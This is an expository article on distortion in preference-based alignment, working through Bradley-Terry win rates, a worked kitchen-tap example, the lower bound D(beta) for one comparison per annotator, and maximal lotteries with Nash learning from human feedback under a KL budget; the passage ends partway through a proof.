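# Distortion bounds for turning one pairwise comparison per annotator into a policy

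## Comparisons, policies and the definition of distortion

Developers of large language models usually finish a model's training with human feedback. An annotator reads a prompt and two candidate responses and picks the better one, and the developer uses many such picks to train the model to give responses that people like. The best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), fits a score to the picks and then trains the model to score well. These methods mostly assume that annotators judge quality on one common scale, with some noise. If people want different things, there is no common scale, and a pick shows which response someone preferred but not how much it mattered to them.

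Distortion measures how much utility people can lose because of that gap. It is the worst-case ratio of the highest average utility a model could have given the population to the average utility the trained model gives it. A distortion of 1 means no loss, while a distortion of 2 means that the population may get only half the average utility it could have had.

Ariel Procaccia and Jeffrey Rosenschein introduced distortion in 2006 for elections in which voters submit rankings. Anshelevich, Filos-Ratsikas and colleagues recount this in their 2021 survey, *Distortion in Social Choice Problems*, which opens with an example where voters are evenly split between two options, a and b. Suppose a's supporters value both options at about 1/2, while b's supporters value b at 1 and a at 0. The total value of b is then about three times that of a, even though the ballots are tied. In *Distortion of AI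 Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) adapted distortion to language models by assuming that people choose with some randomness and requiring the trained model to stay near the model it started from.

Annotators disagree, but the rate depends on what counts as disagreement. MultiPref, a public dataset of about 10,000 comparisons, has labels from two crowdworkers and two screened experts on each item. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts disagreed on 50.1% of items. Experts and crowdworkers chose opposite winners less often, on 9.2% of the items where each pair was unanimous. In HelpSteer2, a similar dataset, *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports clear conflict on 24% of the examples, after setting aside ties and slight preferences.

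### One prompt, three responses

Consider a prompt in which a user says the kitchen tap drips and asks what to do. The three candidate responses are a full repair guide, a two-line note on the likely cause, and advice to call a plumber. A quarter of the population own their homes and some tools, and want the guide. The rest are renters, who have no use for the guide. They get a little value from the note, which they can forward to the landlord, and less from the advice.

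| | Guide | Note | Plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to owners (25%) | 1 | 0 | 0.025 |
| Utility to renters (75%) | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average utility | 0.25 | 0.15 | 0.081 |

In general there are m responses, and each annotator has a utility vector u = (u(1), …, u(m)) whose entries lie between 0 and 1. The reward profile is the distribution of these vectors across the population; the first two rows of the table are a reward profile. The average utility of a response x is its expectation over a randomly drawn person:

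AvgUtil(x) = E[u(x)].

A policy π is a probability distribution over the responses, and AvgUtil(π) is the expected value of AvgUtil(x) when x is drawn from π. (Voting theorists call the responses "alternatives" and the policy a "lottery".) This value cannot exceed the AvgUtil of the best single response, so with no other restriction the best policy here always gives the guide, for an average of 0.25.

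### From utilities to win rates

The developer never sees that table, only picks. The Bradley-Terry model supplies the link between the two. A person with utilities u picks x over y with probability

σ(β(u(x) − u(y))), where σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^(−t)).

The function σ rises in an S-shape from 0 to 1 and equals 1/2 when the two utilities are equal. The number β, the inverse temperature, sets how reliably picks follow utilities. Alipour and Goyal (2026), in *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting*, give the standard reading: a person perceives each utility with some random error added, picks whichever looks larger, and the errors shrink as β grows. (The errors follow a Gumbel distribution with scale 1/β.)

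Let β = 4. An owner's utility is 1 higher for the guide than for the note, so an owner comparing the two picks the guide with probability σ(4) = 0.982. A renter's utility is 0.2 higher for the note, so a renter picks the note with probability σ(0.8) = 0.690.

What matters for everything that follows is that the model applies to each person separately, with that person's own utilities. The population as a whole need not obey any Bradley-Terry model. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, prove that a single one cannot in general represent a mixture of them. At the level of the population there is only the win rate, the probability that a randomly drawn annotator picks x over y:

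p(x ≻ y) = E[σ(β(u(x) − u(y)))].

For the guide against the note, it is 0.25 × 0.982 + 0.75 × 0.310 = 0.478. The same calculation gives 0.546 for the guide against the plumber and 0.568 for the note against the plumber.

So the note wins both of its contests, although the guide is worth five thirds as much on average. This happens because σ is S-shaped. An owner's utility difference between guide and note is five times a renter's, but an owner's probability of choosing the preferred option exceeds one half by only about two and a half times as much (0.482 against 0.190), and there are three renters to every owner. In general, one comparison from each of many people reveals the average of σ(βL), where L is a person's utility difference between two options, but the goal depends on the average of L, and the two averages can favour opposite options (Aiyer and Shao, 2026, *How Many Repeated Pairwise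 Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*).

### The definition, and why the number of annotators goes to infinity

A rule f takes a list of comparisons and returns a policy. In the setup of Gölz and colleagues, the developer draws n annotators independently from the population that the model will serve. Each annotator sees two responses, drawn independently from a fixed sampling distribution μ that gives every response some chance of appearing, and picks one. The setup also allows annotators to compare several pairs, but in the basic case each compares only one. The list records which response won and which lost in each comparison, but not who chose. Annotators' identities would add little, because most annotators appear only once.

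Write AvgUtilₙ(f) for the average utility of the policy that f returns, in expectation over the n annotators and their picks. Gölz and colleagues define the distortion of f on one reward profile 𝒟, and then the distortion of f, as

dist(f, 𝒟) = lim supₙ→∞ [ maxₓ AvgUtil(x) / AvgUtilₙ(f) ], and dist(f) = sup over 𝒟 of dist(f, 𝒟).

The order of the two operations matters. The definition first lets the number of annotators go to infinity for a fixed population, then takes the rule's worst case over all populations.

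With finitely many annotators, a rule can fail because of sampling error. Telling a win rate of 0.478 from an even split takes roughly two thousand comparisons of that pair, and with two hundred the guide might well come out ahead of the note by luck. As n grows, the observed share of wins for each pair approaches the true win rate, and this error disappears. If the ratio stays above 1 in the limit, either the rule makes poor use of the win rates or the win rates lack information the rule would need. Gölz and colleagues prove that this lack of information causes some loss for every β > 0, whatever the rule. For particular rules, they also give finite-sample versions of their guarantees, in which the error term shrinks at roughly the rate 1/√n.

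In the tap example, a rule that picks the response that beats every other by majority returns the note once there are enough annotators. Its ratio on this profile is 0.25/0.15 = 1.67. Since the distortion of a rule is a supremum over profiles, this rule has a distortion of at least 1.67 at β = 4.

### The same definition, starting from the data

The developer cannot reliably correct this mistake by choosing the guide, because the three win rates are the only information available and a second population produces the same ones. Everyone in that population has utility 0.046 for the guide, 0.068 for the note and 0 for the plumber. With β = 4, the Bradley-Terry formula again gives win rates of 0.478, 0.546 and 0.568. (They agree to three decimals; changing the owners' 0.025 to about 0.0252 and keeping more digits in the second population makes the match exact.) In this population the note is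 the best response, and a developer who chose the guide would lose a factor of 0.068/0.046 = 1.48.

With one comparison per annotator, each entry in the list is an independent draw whose odds depend only on μ and the win rates. The two populations therefore generate lists with the same distribution at every n, so no statistical test can tell them apart. The second population follows a single Bradley-Terry model. A developer who fitted such a model to the picks of the owners and renters would find a near-perfect fit and might wrongly conclude that everybody agreed.

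Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, build their definition on this observation. Let P be the observed win rates and R(P) the set of all reward profiles, with utilities between 0 and 1, that would produce them. The distortion of a policy π given P is

Dist(π; P) = sup over profiles in R(P) of [ max over π′ of AvgUtil(π′) / AvgUtil(π) ],

where the average utilities are those of the profile in question, and a zero in the denominator makes the ratio infinite. In 2012 Boutilier, Caragiannis and colleagues, in *Optimal Social Choice Functions*, had used the same form for rankings, with the supremum running over all utilities that could lie behind a set of ballots.

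Both definitions involve the same search for the worst population, organized differently. Gölz and colleagues search all populations at once, while Halpern and colleagues group populations by the win rates they produce, find the worst in each group, and then compare the groups. The two definitions give the same number for a rule whose policy converges as the data grow. A rule that keeps switching between policies at exact ties needs slightly more careful treatment. The second definition is often easier to think with because it measures how bad a policy could be given the data, which is what a developer would want to know.

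This is also why policies should be allowed to randomise. On the two populations above, always giving the note can lose a factor of 1.67, and always giving the guide can lose a factor of 1.48. A policy that gives the guide 55% of the time and the note otherwise loses a factor of about 1.22 on either population. R(P) has many other members, and some may be harder on this mixture, so 1.22 is again only a lower limit on its distortion.

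Picks depend on differences in utility, so adding a constant to all of a person's utilities changes no win rate. It also preserves the order of the responses by average utility, but it does change the ratio. If 0.5 is added to every utility in the second population, the loss from choosing the guide falls from a factor of 1.48 to 0.568/0.546, or 1.04. The worst-case ratio therefore tends to come from populations whose utilities are near zero, where a small absolute loss is a large relative one. Restricting utilities to the range from 0 to 1 is meant to fix the scale, and Gölz and colleagues point out that this is a weaker requirement than the normalisations common in voting theory, such as requiring each person's utilities to sum to 1.

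### With and without a KL budget

So far the policy could be any distribution over the responses. Gölz and colleagues call this the social choice setting; "unconstrained" is a plainer name. Real training starts from a pre-trained model and tries not to wander far from it, partly because that model's fluency and knowledge are worth keeping. The formal version has a reference policy π_ref, which is the pre-trained model's own distribution over responses, and a KL budget τ. The trained policy must satisfy

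KL(π ‖ π_ref) = Σₓ π(x) log(π(x)/π_ref(x)) ≤ τ.

The left side is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two policies are identical and grows as π shifts probability to responses that π_ref rarely gives.

Suppose the pre-trained model recommends a plumber 80% of the time and gives the guide and the note 10% each. A policy that always gives the guide has a KL divergence of log 10, about 2.30, from that model. If the divergence is limited to 0.5, the best policy for the owners and renters gives the guide about 48% of the time, the note 12% and the plumber 40%. Its average utility is 0.171, well below 0.25.

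That shortfall comes from the budget, not the data, so it should not count against the rule. The benchmark in the constrained setting is therefore the best policy within the same budget, and the supremum is taken over reference policies and budgets as well as reward profiles. The unconstrained setting is the special case of a large budget. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026) note in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* that the constraint has no effect once τ reaches log(1/p), where p is the smallest probability in π_ref. Any loss that is unavoidable without a budget is therefore also unavoidable in the general problem. Guarantees do not carry over as easily, because a rule that would reach a good policy without the constraint may use a small budget badly.

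Practitioners rarely set a hard budget. They subtract from the training objective a penalty proportional to the divergence, and training determines how far the policy diverges. Gölz and colleagues show that for RLHF and for Nash learning from human feedback (a method that trains directly against pairwise preferences), a policy that is optimal under the penalty is also optimal under a budget equal to its own divergence. They still fix the budget τ in advance when they define distortion. If the benchmark were limited to whatever divergence each method used, a method that ignored the data and returned the pre-trained model would have a distortion of 1, the best possible.

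### What the model takes for granted

The analysis treats one prompt at a time and assumes that the policy can take any distribution on it. Neither holds in practice. Halpern and colleagues stress that real feedback covers a sparse set of prompts and responses, from which a reward model has to generalise, and that restricting the reward model's form can itself cause errors. In extreme cases, the restricted model ranks a response below one that every annotator likes less. Assuming unlimited annotators on a single prompt favours the developer. A loss that persists under this assumption is serious, because sparser data will not remove it. A guarantee proved under the same assumption carries less weight, because it covers only the part of the pipeline that the analysis models.

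Everyone shares the same β. This is a strong assumption because only the product of β and the utility difference enters the formula. A careless annotator with strong preferences can therefore make the same choices as a careful one with mild preferences. If β varied from person to person in unknown ways, even unlimited comparisons from one person would not reveal the size of that person's utility differences.

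Averaging also assumes that one person's 0.2 and another's 1 are on a common scale, which Boutilier and colleagues list among the premises of the utilitarian approach. Shirali and colleagues offer a partial defence of the average. They prove that, under mild conditions, a rule for combining people's rewards orders responses the same way for every set of rewards that fits the preference data only if the rule is a weighted sum plus a constant. Ranking responses by the worst-off person's reward fails this test. Equal weights are the natural choice, though the proof does not require them.

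Finally, the benchmark is the best single policy for everyone. Brodkey and colleagues give the smallest example where this matters. There are two responses and two equally common types of user, and each type gets utility 1 from a different response and 0 from the other. Any policy that treats all users the same has average utility 1/2. A system that could distinguish the types would reach 1, so its "distortion" against the benchmark would be 1/2, below the supposed minimum of 1. A single policy makes sense where the system cannot identify who is asking, or where, as Shirali and colleagues suggest, a shared standard of truth or safety matters more than individual taste.

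## A lower bound that no rule can escape

In the tap example, two populations produced the same three win rates but had different best responses, so any choice risked a loss. That was one set of numbers at one value of β. Gölz and colleagues prove a general version, their Theorem 3. With one comparison per annotator and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion smaller than

D(β) = (β/2) · (1 + e^(−β))/(1 − e^(−β)).

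The developer may know β exactly, and may have unlimited computing power and as many annotators as anyone could want. None of this helps.

### Two responses, one win rate

Let β = ln 99, about 4.60, the value Gölz and colleagues use for their own illustration. Someone with utility 1 for one response and 0 for the other then picks the better one 99% of the time. Consider two responses, a and b, and this population:

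| | 40% of people | 60% of people | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility of a | 1 | 0 | 0.40 |
| Utility of b | 0 | 0.34 | 0.20 |

A randomly drawn annotator picks a with probability 0.4 × 0.99 + 0.6 × 0.173 = 0.500, so the two options tie, although a is worth about twice as much on average as the other option.

If we swap the names, 40% of people have utility 1 for b and the other 60% have utility 0.34 for a. The win rate is still 0.500, but b now has about twice the average utility of a. One comparison from each of a million annotators would look the same in both populations.

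This again happens because σ is S-shaped. A utility difference of 0.34 moves a person's choice probability two thirds as far from one half as a difference of 1 does.

The problem does not depend on an exact tie. Suppose 27% of people have utility 1 for b and 0 for a, while the other 73% prefer a by 0.365. The average utilities are then equal, yet a wins 62% of comparisons. That is the highest win rate possible with equal averages at this β. On a graph of σ(βL) against L, the straight line through the points at L = −1 and L = 0.365 never falls below the curve, so no mixture of people can produce a win rate above that line. A response that wins more than 62% of the time must therefore have the higher average utility. For any win rate between 38% and 62%, either response could have the higher average utility.

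If a's supporters and b's supporters have the same distribution of preference strengths, the response with more supporters wins the comparison and also has the higher average utility. The response with lower average utility can win only if one side cares more than the other.

### When win rates are enough

The problem arises for every link between utility differences and choice probabilities except a linear one, as Halpern and colleagues point out. Suppose people picked x over y with probability 1/2 + c(u(x) − u(y)), for some constant c between 0 and 1/2. Averaging over the population gives

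p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 = c(AvgUtil(x) − AvgUtil(y)).

The win rate now gives the difference in average utility, however much people differ. With enough annotators, a developer could find the best response and reach a distortion of 1.

*Voting Almost Maximizes Social Welfare Despite Limited Communication* (Caragiannis and Procaccia, 2010) showed that a similar trick works in voting. The voters are cooperating machines, such as Mars rovers that must agree on a plan over a poor radio link. Each rover has a utility for every plan, and its utilities sum to 1. With a million plans and a million-point scale, sending all of one rover's utilities would take about 20 million bits, while a vote for one plan takes 20. If each rover votes by a deterministic instruction, such as "vote for your favourite", the best plan can have on the order of m² times the total utility of the winning plan, where m is the number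 of plans.

Suppose instead that each rover votes for a plan with probability equal to the rover's utility for it. The expected number of votes for a plan then equals its total utility, so with many voters the winner's total utility is close to the best plan's. For n voters and m plans, the distortion is at most 1/(1 − 4√(m ln n / n)) whenever the subtracted term is below 1. With 11 plans and a million voters, this bound is about 1.05.

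Each rover sends about as little information as an annotator does, so collecting only one answer per person does not by itself prevent a good result. The problem is that the relationship between utility and choice is nonlinear for annotators, and a developer cannot program them to make it linear.

Win rates are also sufficient if every utility is either 0 or 1. Utility differences can then only be −1, 0 or 1, where σ(βL) equals 0.01, 0.5 and 0.99. These three points lie on a line, so the win rates give the differences in average utility exactly, however much people disagree about which responses are good.

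### What was already known about mixtures

A varied population is in effect a mixture of Bradley-Terry models, and statisticians already knew that comparison data may fail to determine such a mixture. Gölz and colleagues build on earlier results on this, including those by Zhao and Xia and by Zhang and colleagues.

A developer does not need to recover the whole mixture, only to find a response with high average utility. But the two-response example shows that mixtures that fit the same data can disagree about which response that is, and Theorem 3 quantifies the resulting loss in average utility. Gölz and colleagues contrast Theorem 3, in which the developer knows the choice model, with a 2023 result by Wang, Liu and Jin, in which the best policy is indeterminate because the developer does not know it.

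Dropping the Bradley-Terry assumption does not make the data more informative. In *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026) use a model without it. For each question, they separate the overall direction of preference from how much of the disagreement is persistent and how many people have no either-or preference but must pick one anyway. Anonymous binary choices determine only the overall direction, so a tie could come from two groups with firm, opposing preferences, from people who waver, or from people who would have declined to choose if allowed.

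### The proof

The proof uses an extreme version of the owners and renters from the tap example. There are m responses. One of them, a, is the repair guide. The others, b₁ to b₍m−1₎, are different notes that a renter could forward to the landlord. Owners have utility 1 for the guide and 0 for every note. Renters have utility 0 for the guide and a small utility ε for every note. Write

S = σ(β) − 1/2 and s = σ(βε) − 1/2

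for the amounts by which an owner's and a renter's chance of picking the preferred response exceeds one half. Let owners make up a share s/(S + s) of the population and renters the remaining S/(S + s).

(Written out, the owners' share is (σ(βε) − 1/2)/(σ(β) + σ(βε) − 1). The appendix by Gölz and colleagues prints that fraction for both groups, which is a misprint. The numerator for the larger group should be σ(β) − 1/2, and the later lines of their proof use the right value.)

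With these shares, each option wins any comparison with probability 1/2. Nobody prefers one note to another, so the win rate between two notes is 1/2. When the guide is compared with a note, owners raise the guide's win rate from 1/2 by S · s/(S + s) and renters lower it by s · S/(S + s), so the two effects cancel.

The guide is nevertheless the best response. Its average utility is s/(S + s), while that of each note is εS/(S + s). The notes are therefore worth a fraction

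r = εS/s

of the guide, and r is below 1 because σ rises more slowly as utility differences grow.

Relabeling the responses gives m versions of this population, one for each response that could be the guide. Each comparison is a fair coin toss in every version, so the data have the same distribution in all of them, for any number of annotators. A rule therefore returns any given response with the same probability in all m versions, where the probability is over both the data and any randomness in the rule.

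Those m probabilities sum to 1, so at least one response gets probability 1/m or less. In the version where that response is the valuable one, the rule gives it with some probability P ≤ 1/m and gives the ordinary responses the rest of the time. As a fraction of the best achievable average utility, the rule's expected result is

P + (1 − P)r ≤ r + (1 − r)/m.

(The neglected response may change as the number of annotators n grows. Since there are only m responses, one of them must be the neglected one at infinitely many values of n. The definition of distortion takes an upper limit over n, so that is enough.)

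Finally, let m grow, which removes the second term and leaves a distortion of at least 1/r = s/(εS). Then let ε shrink. The slope of σ at zero is 1/4, so s is approximately βε/4 and the ratio approaches

β/(4S) = β/(4(σ(β) − 1/2)) = D(β).

The last step uses the identity σ(β) − 1/2 = (1/2)(1 − e^(−β))/(1 + e^(−β)).

D(β) compares two slopes. The first is the slope of σ at zero, which is how much the win rate changes per unit of utility when a preference is very mild. The second is the slope of the straight line from the middle of the curve to its value at β, which is the average change per unit for the strongest possible preference. At β = ln 99 the slopes are 0.25 and 0.107, so a unit of utility affects the win rate 2.34 times as much when it belongs to people with very mild preferences as when it belongs to people with the strongest.

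### The numbers, with eleven responses

Take β = ln 99 and ε = 0.1, with one guide and ten notes. Then S = 0.49 and s = 0.113, which makes 18.7% of the population owners and 81.3% renters. An owner picks the guide over a note with probability 0.99 and a renter does so with probability 0.387, so the guide's win rate is

0.187 × 0.99 + 0.813 × 0.387 = 0.500.

The guide has an average utility of 0.187 and each note has 0.081. The ratio is 2.30, already close to the limit of 2.34.

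The developer sees an eleven-way tie. The safest policy within this family is to pick a response at random, which gives an average utility of 0.091 and loses a factor of 2.06. Any other policy does worse in at least one of the eleven versions. In practice, a developer who saw such a tie would probably conclude that the responses were equally good and leave the model unchanged.

With fewer responses the bound is weaker, because a random pick hits the valuable response more often. Letting ε shrink while m stays fixed gives a lower bound of mD(β)/(m + D(β) − 1). At β = ln 99 the values are:

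| Number of responses | 2 | 3 | 5 | 10 | 50 | No limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lower bound from this family | 1.40 | 1.62 | 1.85 | 2.07 | 2.28 | 2.34 |

(This is the form that follows from the proof by Brodkey and colleagues. Gölz and colleagues round one term up, which makes no difference in the limit but weakens the bound when m is small.)

Part of the weakness at small m comes from the choice of family. With two responses, a near-tie causes a larger unavoidable loss than a tie. Suppose x beats y in 50.1% of comparisons. In one population that fits, about 0.2% of people have utility 1 for x, and all other utilities are 0. Another is a slightly adjusted version of the owners-and-renters construction with ε = 0.1, where y is the valuable response and is worth 2.28 times as much as x. A policy that gives x with probability P loses a factor of 1/P in the first population and 1/(1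 − P + P/2.28) in the second. The best compromise is P = 0.64, which loses a factor of 1.56 in both. Moving closer to the tie and shrinking ε raises this to 2 − 1/D(β), or 1.57.

The loss reaches 2.34 in the large-m limit only if there are many responses that really differ, each of which could plausibly be the one a minority badly needs. A language model can produce an enormous number of responses, but they may not differ in this way. The proof treats responses as bare labels, any of which could be the one the minority needs. A developer who can read the texts would notice that ten of the eleven are variations on a note to the landlord, and could treat them as one. That leaves two responses, for which these arguments guarantee a loss of only 1.57.

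### Choosing the pairs adaptively

So far, the pair each annotator sees has been chosen at random. Brodkey and colleagues prove in their Theorem 6 that the guarantee does not improve if a developer instead uses the early answers to focus later comparisons on the most promising responses.

The proof uses the same family of populations. Whatever pair the developer chooses, and whatever earlier annotators picked, the next annotator is a fresh draw from the population and is equally likely to pick either response. The complete record of questions and answers therefore has the same distribution in all m versions, and the rest of the proof needs no changes.

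Their theorem also strengthens the original in another way. For any target better than 1/D(β) of the best average utility, they find a number of responses at which no algorithm can guarantee it at any sample size, so the result does not depend on letting n go to infinity. It allows the policy to use facts about each user too, as long as those facts are unrelated to what users want. (Informative facts, such as membership of a group with shared tastes, are a different matter.)

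All these bounds allow the rule to return a random mixture of responses. Alipour and Goyal show that some deterministic rules, which always return a single response, must do worse. These rules round win margins to a fixed precision before using them, and they include rules that use only the winner of each contest. For large β, their distortion is at least about (5/8)β, compared with roughly β/2 for the general lower bound. Randomising can therefore reduce worst-case distortion, at least compared with rules of this type.

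### Two or more comparisons from each annotator

The proof fails if annotators answer more than one question, because two answers from the same person are related, even though each answer alone is still a fair coin toss.

In the eleven-response example, suppose an annotator compares the guide with the first note and then with the second, and the two answers are independent once the annotator's utilities are fixed. An owner picks the guide both times with probability 0.99², and a renter with probability 0.387². Across the population, the guide wins both comparisons 30.5% of the time. If the first note took the guide's place and faced two other notes, it would win both 25% of the time, the same as two independent coin tosses. With enough annotators, the developer could use this difference to identify the guide.

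Gölz and colleagues therefore prove the bound for two or more comparisons only for rules that meet a condition. If there is a Condorcet loser, a response that loses to every other response by majority, the rule must give it a probability of at most 1/m. Alipour and Goyal call this the probabilistic Condorcet loser criterion.

The only change to the proof is that the renters' utility for every note is slightly more than ε instead of ε. The population shares stay the same. The guide now narrowly loses every contest, so it is a Condorcet loser. In the example, raising the renters' utility from 0.1 to 0.105 gives the guide a win rate of 49.6% against each note, although it is still worth 2.19 times as much as a note. A rule in the restricted class must give the guide with probability at most 1/m, no matter how clearly the pairs of answers point to it. As ε and the extra utility both go to zero,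 the bound returns to D(β).

A similar change covers rules that always give at least 1 − 1/m probability to a Condorcet winner, a response that beats every other response by majority. For these rules, only one of the notes needs the extra utility.

This extension is weaker than the theorem for single comparisons, which holds because the necessary information is missing. With two comparisons per person, the information may be there, but the condition imposed on the rule prevents it from using that information. Gölz and colleagues defend the condition by pointing out that many desirable voting rules satisfy it, including the Borda rule and maximal lotteries. They call a rule that would use the correlations to find the guide "arguably unnatural".

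That view is reasonable for elections, where voters expect a candidate who loses every head-to-head contest to lose the election. It is less convincing when the goal is average utility, because in this example a rule that meets the criterion must avoid the best response. Rules that make proper use of several answers from each person can do better, so the extension is best read as a limit on familiar voting rules.

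### What a worst-case ratio leaves out

The lower bound applies to the worst-case population and does not measure how often a developer will encounter one like it. In such a population, a minority with strong preferences must almost exactly balance a majority with weak ones, and the strong preferences must be concentrated on one response that the developer cannot identify.

The populations that push the ratio towards D(β) are also ones in which very little is at stake. Here is the family for several values of ε, again at β = ln 99:

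| Renters' utility for a note (ε) | Share of owners | Average utility of guide | Average utility of a note | Ratio | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 2.3% | 0.023 | 0.010 | 2.34 | 0.013 |
| 0.1 | 18.7% | 0.187 | 0.081 | 2.30 | 0.106 |
| 0.35 | 40.5% | 0.405 | 0.208 | 1.94 | 0.196 |
| 0.7 | 48.5% | 0.485 | 0.361 | 1.35 | 0.125 |

The ratio in the proof approaches its largest value as ε goes to zero. In that limit, nearly everyone is a renter who barely cares, and the difference in average utility also goes to zero. The difference is largest near ε = 0.35, where it is about 0.20 and the ratio is below 2.

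A loss of 0.20 is a fifth of the full utility scale, so the theorem also covers substantial losses. By the same relabelling argument, any rule that gets one comparison per annotator must lose nearly that much in some population when there are many responses. Which populations should concern a developer depends on whether they care about absolute losses or ratios.

### Where utility zero lies

A more basic objection is that adding a constant to a person's utilities changes the ratio but not the choices. In the example with ε = 0.1, raising the renters' utilities by 0.9 means they value the guide at 0.9 and each note at 1. Perhaps they are glad to get any competent answer and only slightly prefer one they can forward. All utilities still lie between 0 and 1. The average utility of the guide becomes 0.919 and that of each note 0.813, so the ratio falls from 2.30 to 1.13, while the difference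 is still 0.106.

No amount of comparison data can show which description of the renters is right. Aiyer and Shao, who rank language models by average utility, assign one arbitrarily chosen reference model a utility of zero for every user and measure the other models relative to it. This choice doesn't affect the ranking, but it does change the ratio between two models' average utilities.

One reply is to define zero as the utility of each person's least preferred response on the list. That rules out the shifted population but does not weaken the theorem, because everyone in the original family already has a worst response with utility zero. Requiring each person's utilities to sum to 1 does not weaken the theorem either, because setting ε = 1/(m − 1) satisfies it, and ε then shrinks as m grows. The eleven-response example meets this requirement, since ten notes at 0.1 each sum to 1.

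The theorem still holds if everyone must also have a favourite response with utility 1. In this case, each renter gets one favourite among the notes, chosen at random, and the renter's utility for the others stays at ε. With many notes, each is the favourite of so few people that the averages hardly change, and a slight change in the owners' share restores the ties.

So the bound holds under any of the usual conventions. How much the ratio matters in practice depends on how good the worst response on the list is. If that response is useless or harmful, a policy that achieves only 43% of the possible improvement over it (1/D(β) at β = ln 99) is poor. If every response on the list is decent, the same policy may be nearly as good as the best.

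The additive loss avoids the problem. Brodkey and colleagues give an upper bound in this form, their Theorem 7, which measures from each person's favourite response and not from zero. Let R be the average utility people would get if each received their own favourite response, minus the average utility of the best single policy. R is the price of serving everyone with one policy, including any cost of the KL budget. Consider a policy that no other allowed policy beats on average in pairwise comparison, which is the property behind the rule that attains D(β). The theorem implies that its average utility falls short of the best by at most

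(D(β) − 1) · R.

If one allowed policy gives everybody a favourite response, R is zero and there is no loss at any β. At β = ln 99, the bound is 1.34 times R.

The example of the owners and renters shows that this bound cannot be much improved in general. Owners would get 1 from their favourite response and renters would get ε, so R equals the average utility of a note. A policy that always gives notes ties with every other policy in pairwise comparison. At ε = 0.01, the theorem's bound on the loss is 0.0131, and this policy loses 0.0131. At ε = 0.35, the bound is 0.280, and the policy loses 0.196.

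## A rule that attains the bound: maximal lotteries and Nash learning

With one comparison per annotator and many responses, no rule can guarantee a distortion below D(β). One rule achieves this bound using only the win rates. It returns a policy that has at least a 50% chance of winning against any other policy when each produces a response and a random annotator picks between the two. Voting theorists call such a policy a maximal lottery. Nash learning from human feedback (NLHF) trains a language model towards the same kind of policy, while limiting how far the model may move from its starting point.

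### A game between two policies

For each pair of responses, define the margin

M(x, y) = p(x ≻ y) − p(y ≻ x) = 2p(x ≻ y) − 1.

It is positive when a majority picks x, and M(y, x) = −M(x, y). The table of all these margins is the margin matrix.

In a two-player game, each player names a response without seeing the other's choice. If they name x and y, the first player receives M(x, y) and the second loses the same amount. Players may randomise, so a strategy is a policy. A maximal lottery is an equilibrium strategy of this game, a policy whose expected margin against every other policy is at least zero. One always exists because the players have identical options and neither has an advantage, so von Neumann's minimax theorem implies that some strategy at least breaks even against every opponent.

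Kreweras proposed maximal lotteries in 1965, and Fishburn developed them in the 1980s. Halpern and colleagues note that others have since rediscovered the idea, including machine learning researchers who called it the von Neumann winner.

If one response beats every other by majority, the maximal lottery always gives that response. With the owners and renters at β = 4, it always gives the note and so loses a factor of 1.67.

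Randomising matters when the majorities form a cycle. Here is another population for the dripping tap, with β = ln 99:

| | Guide | Note | Plumber |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility to handy owners (40%) | 1 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Utility to renters (35%) | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Utility to other owners (25%) | 0.5 | 0 | 1 |
| Average utility | 0.525 | 0.55 | 0.425 |

The guide beats the note with 59.4% of picks, the note beats the plumber with 68.4%, and the plumber beats the guide with 54.9%. Each person ranks the responses consistently, but the majority preferences form a cycle. A player who always named the same response would therefore lose to an opponent who named the one that beats it.

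The margins are 0.188 for guide over note, 0.368 for note over plumber and 0.098 for plumber over guide. In a three-way cycle, the equilibrium gives each response a probability proportional to the margin between the other two, which is 56% for the guide, 15% for the note and 29% for the plumber. Against an opponent who always names the guide, this policy gains 0.288 × 0.098 from naming the plumber and loses 0.150 × 0.188 from naming the note. Both products are 0.028, so the policy breaks even, as it does against opponents who always name the note or the plumber.

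This policy has an average utility of 0.500, while always giving the note has 0.55, which is 1.10 times as high. The note has the highest average utility but gets the smallest probability, because the margin between the guide and the plumber is the smallest of the three pairwise margins.

With more responses there is no such shortcut, but Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues (2025), in *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery*, point out that a linear program finds the equilibrium in polynomial time. Halpern and colleagues report that adding an approximate copy of a response can change the lottery, however close the match, although adding an exact copy does no harm. For example, if annotators very slightly favour one of two otherwise equivalent paraphrases of the note, the lottery gives the favoured one the combined probability of both.

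### Playing the game within a KL budget

*Nash Learning from Human Feedback* (Munos, Valko and colleagues, 2023) proposed training language models towards this equilibrium. The scores that RLHF learns cannot represent a cycle, so the method instead uses a preference model that takes two responses and predicts the first one's win rate against the second. The language model and an opponent policy each generate a response, and the predicted win rate of the language model's response is its reward.

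Gölz and colleagues study a version with a hard budget. Let B be the set of policies whose KL divergence from the reference policy is at most τ. Both players must choose from B:

π_NLHF = argmax over π₁ in B of [ min over π₂ in B of E[M(x₁, x₂)] ],

where x₁ comes from π₁ and x₂ from π₂. The limit has to apply to the opponent as well, because a policy confined to B might be unable to break even against an opponent free to give any response.

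For the same owners and renters at β = 4, with a pre-trained model that recommends a plumber 80% of the time and a KL budget of 0.5, the equilibrium policy gives the guide 21% of the time, the note 43% and the plumber 36%. Its average utility is 0.146, up from 0.105 for the pre-trained model. The best policy within the budget reaches 0.171, which is 1.17 times the utility NLHF achieves.

### From win rates to average utility

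The guarantee for NLHF rests on an inequality that Gölz and colleagues call the linearisation lemma. It uses the two slopes that D(β) compares: L = 1/4 for the tangent to σ at zero, and ℓ = (σ(β) − 1/2)/β for the chord from 0 to β. For any two responses,

p(x ≻ y) − 1/2 ≤ β(L · AvgUtil(x) − ℓ · AvgUtil(y)).

To prove it, start with one person and let d = u(x) − u(y).

- If d ≥ 0, the curve σ is concave over the relevant range and lies below its tangent at zero, so σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ βLd.
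- If d < 0, the curve is convex and lies below the chord from −β to 0. By symmetry this chord also has slope ℓ, so σ(βd) − 1/2 ≤ βℓd.

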